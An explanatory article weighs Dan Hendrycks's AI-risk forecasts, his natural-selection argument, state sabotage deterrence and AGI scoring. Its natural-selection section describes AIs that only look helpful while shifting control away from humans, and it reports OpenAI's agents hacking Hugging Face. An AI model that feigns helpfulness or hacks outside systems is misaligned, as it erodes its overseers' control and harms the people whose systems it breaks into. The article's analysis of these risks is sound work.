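Scores on the new versions can't be used to check the 2025 forecast. HLE-Rolling has harder questions by design, so a model may score lower on it without being weaker. HLE-Diamond includes images in 272 of its 1,000 questions, about twice the share in the original. Artificial Analysis had tested models only on the original's text-only questions. A drop from 55% on the old test to, say, 45% on a new one could come entirely from the change of questions.

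## Hendrycks's forecasts on timelines and risk

Hendrycks's statements about AI risk and timelines are much harder to check than his forecast for Humanity's Last Exam. Most of them have no deadline, and several are available only as other people's quotations or paraphrases:

| Date | Statement | Where the wording comes from | Type and deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | His probability of an AI catastrophe was about 20% | His own recollection in 2023, quoted in a list | Probability, no deadline | Not scorable |
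| March 2023 | Natural selection favors AIs over humans | The title of his paper | General tendency, no deadline | Not scorable |
| 2023 | His probability of an AI catastrophe was above 80% | The same list | Probability, no deadline | Not scorable |
| 2023 | An international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe | A journalist's paraphrase | Conditional, no deadline | Not scorable |
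| January 2025 | Scores on Humanity's Last Exam would rise quickly and perhaps pass 50% | A newspaper interview | Hedged, end of 2025 | Rose quickly, to about 41% without tools and 53% with them |
| June 2025 | Only years, not decades, remain to prevent catastrophe | A podcast's description of the episode | Vague deadline | Open |
| September 2026 | Utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction | His own article | Hedged, no deadline | Not scorable |

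Of Hendrycks's forecasts, only the one for Humanity's Last Exam had a deadline that has now passed. Readers could easily mistake a colleague's forecast of human-level AI, with deadlines in 2028 and 2030, for his.

### His probability of catastrophe

In 2023 Hendrycks said his "p(doom)" was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. P(doom) is a person's best guess at the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a list of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns of human extinction from AI. The quotation starts partway through a sentence, so the original may have included a qualification.

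A rise from 20% to 80% is a very large change of mind. In terms of odds, it goes from 1 to 4 against catastrophe to 4 to 1 in favor, and the standard rule for updating a probability is:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if catastrophe is coming / how likely it is if not)

The odds grew by a factor of 16. For new evidence alone to justify that increase, what Hendrycks learned in those two years would have to be 16 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. The period included Minerva's jump on MATH and the release of GPT-4, but Hendrycks gives no reasons in the quotation. He may also have reconsidered evidence he already had.

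In 2023, Hendrycks also predicted that an international AI arms race, if one began, would have an 80% chance of ending in a deadly catastrophe, according to a profile in TIME. He expected militaries to recognize AI's importance as it became more powerful, and he feared such a race would follow unless countries coordinated closely.

The two figures do not fit together easily. If they refer to the same kind of catastrophe, the overall risk is a weighted average:

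overall risk = P(race) × 80% + P(no race) × risk without a race

The average can exceed 80% only if the risk without a race is above 80%. Avoiding a race would then make the world no safer, which is the opposite of what he argued. If he had thought a race 90% likely and the risk without one 30%, for example, the overall figure would have been 75%. The most charitable explanation is that he was rounding or had different catastrophes in mind. Either way, the figures are too rough for the difference between 75% and 85% to mean much.

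Hendrycks does not seem to have published a new figure since 2023. In June 2025 he debated AI timelines on the Machine Learning Street Talk episode *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expected human-level AI by 2028, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is skeptical of current methods. The episode's description summarizes Hendrycks's position as "only years, not decades, to prevent catastrophe". Two months later *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) included him among campaigners who were becoming more fatalistic. But the article's most fatalistic remark, "We've run out of time", came from Nate Soares, who leads another organization concerned with extinction from AI.

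Hendrycks (2026) gave a different reason for concern in *Suicidal Compassion*, an article published in September 2026. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. He argued that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. He was apparently still advising AI companies when he published the article. He was warning about people's motives, and didn't indicate whether his 80% estimate had changed.

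Few prominent researchers have given a figure as high as Hendrycks's. In the list that quotes him, Kokotajlo says 70%, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio about 20%, and Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, 46%. How each person defines the risk can affect the figure as much as their opinion does. Christiano's 46% is his probability that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but he gives a 20% probability that most humans will die in the same period.

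Even one person's estimates can differ widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. In the list, his personal estimate of the existential threat is more than 50%.

There is "no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A weather forecaster's probabilities can be checked against hundreds of days of weather, but p(doom) concerns a single event. If a forecast of 80% has no deadline, survival until 2040 would not be strong evidence against it, because the catastrophe could still come later, and if it did, there might be no one left to confirm that Hendrycks had been right.

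*If Anyone Builds It* also objects to single-number estimates of risk because people can give the same high number for opposite reasons, some thinking that humanity can't prevent a catastrophe and others that it can but won't. Hendrycks seems closer to the second view, since he made his forecast about an arms race conditional on a failure of coordination.

### The natural selection argument

Hendrycks set out one of his main reasons for expecting disaster in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which he wrote alone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a longer paper he co-wrote a few months later, repeats the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

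1. Natural selection does not require biology. It works on anything that varies, passes its traits on to later versions, and leaves more or fewer copies depending on those traits. AI systems fit this description, because developers build many of them, reuse the designs that succeed and drop the rest.
2. Companies that automate more work tend to beat those that automate less. Over time this produces a large population of competing AIs that people may struggle to control.
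3. Selection often favors selfish traits, so the AIs that spread most widely will tend to have them.
4. AIs could become so embedded in society that people can no longer reverse their influence.

"Selfish" here describes any trait that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, whether or not an AI intends it. An AI that helps people develop a more intelligent but less interpretable successor has behaved selfishly, because humans end up with less control. This broad definition makes the third step easier to accept, but it also weakens the conclusion, because an AI can be selfish in this sense while doing exactly what its developers asked.

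A trait needs only a small advantage to spread. Suppose half of all AI systems have a selfish trait, and people make three copies of each system with the trait for every two of each system without it. The share with the trait rises to 60% after one round of copying and 88% after five.

The strongest reply is that people do the copying, so they can reverse those numbers. Farmers bred the more docile cattle, so animals that attacked people left fewer descendants. Customers, companies and regulators could likewise reject AI systems that work against them, and competition would then make AI safer. If people made three copies of each helpful system for every two of each selfish one, the selfish share would fall from 50% to 12% in five rounds.

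The reply is convincing for harms that are quick and visible, but much less so for a gradual loss of control, which is what Hendrycks mainly had in mind. Buyers will notice a system that deletes their files, and its developer will lose business. They are less likely to notice one that only looks helpful, or that makes their company a little more dependent on AI each year. Even a company that did notice might keep the system if its competitors were using it too.

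Some recent evidence supports the premise of competition. Researchers told NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable and autonomous systems while safety fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). Public concern had grown after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But one incident can't show that selection favors such behavior, since customers may avoid a system known for hacking. A proper test would check, across successive generations of models, whether those that gained users were more selfish than those that lost them.

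### Competition between states

Hendrycks considered competition between countries more dangerous than competition between companies, and told TIME that "corporate labs are potentially a bit of a distraction". His 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival was close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate others, and the threat of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying.

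This is difficult to check against events. If no government sabotages a rival's AI project, the threat may have worked, or it may never have existed. If one does, it will probably try to keep the attack secret. The theory also needs a point at which rivals would act. When Kevin Frazier of Lawfare suggested in an interview that superhuman ability in cyberattacks or biological weapons would be enough to start the process, Hendrycks answered, "It would depend." The clearest evidence against him would be a country openly approaching superintelligence while rivals capable of sabotage did nothing.

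### *A Definition of AGI*

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have a similar problem, because people disagree about what the term means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors included Bengio and Marcus, who disagree on many other questions.

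They based their scoring on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the paper gives ten of them ten points each:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
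| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Typical tasks include recalling someone the model met yesterday or a grocery list from an earlier conversation. In memory retrieval, both models got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes tasks such as mentally rotating a shape.

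The score is not a forecast, and Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that it does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. It leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge. Unlike MMLU, it has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a model by hand on the tasks the paper describes, using the best tests available at the time, so two careful testers could reach different totals.

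### The forecast for 2028 and 2030

The dated forecast appeared the same month in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article on the website AI Frontiers. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The article attributes these probabilities to Adam Khoja alone. Khoja works at the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the paper, but according to a note above the article, his opinions are not necessarily those of the other authors. The forecast should not be counted as Hendrycks's, although he presumably knew of it because he gave "substantial input" while Khoja and Hiscott were drafting the article.

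Khoja and Hiscott reached their conclusion by asking what kind of advance each missing ability would need. They expected ordinary research and engineering to fix most of the gaps. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for instance, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. They were less sure about intuitive physics, where the best models were only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible, but they thought ordinary progress could help there too.

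Long-term memory was the exception. Developers freeze a model after training, so it learns nothing lasting from its users, and putting old conversations into the prompt is impractical over weeks or months. Khoja and Hiscott thought solving this would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. The forecast depends heavily on that judgment, because a model with full marks on the other nine abilities would score only 90% and would need at least half the points for memory storage to reach 95%.

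The published total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that pace it would reach 95% around September 2028, nearly the same date as Khoja's 50% estimate. But two totals are as weak a basis for a trend as they were for MATH. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and memory storage did not improve.

Khoja later wrote that the latest models had made him "more confident in the forecast", without changing the probabilities. Neither deadline has passed. The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The first deadline will reveal little, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The 80% forecast for 2030 will be more informative, since it will score 0.04 if the event happens by then and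 0.64 if it doesn't.

### Criticism of the scoring

Adding up ten abilities lets strength in one make up for a complete lack of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that human intelligence does not work this way, because a person with an extreme deficit in one area usually struggles in everyday life. It proposes a generalized mean, which has an adjustable exponent *p*:

score = (average of each ability's score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

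With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and lower values penalize uneven profiles more heavily. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-4's total falls from 27% to about 15% and GPT-5's from 57% to about 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and both models score zero because neither has any long-term memory storage.

This is a good objection to Khoja and Hiscott's description of GPT-5 as "halfway to AGI". They wrote that the full system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", which is hard to reconcile with a simple average. The objection matters much less for their forecast, because a model with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on memory storage would score 95% by the ordinary average, 94% at *p* = 0.5 and 93% by the geometric mean.

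More basically, tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that decades of evidence from human test-takers can't settle whether they do. The theory behind the ten abilities is well established, but Hendrycks and his co-authors made their own choices about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. For example, they gave speed the same weight as reasoning, while someone who cared mainly about scientific research would probably choose different weights.

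### Claims that AGI arrived in 2026

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus then pointed to a list of ten tasks from one of his bets instead of the definition he had helped write a year earlier.

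Hendrycks and his co-authors do not seem to have scored Astra. Its results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals, show how much a score can depend on memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next (AGI Society, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*). Anyone scoring Astra would have to decide whether such software counts as part of the model.

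According to Forrester, even with that help, Astra did not keep what it had learned after a run ended. If so, it would probably get few or no points for long-term memory storage, and it would need at least five to reach Khoja's 95% threshold, even with full marks on everything else.
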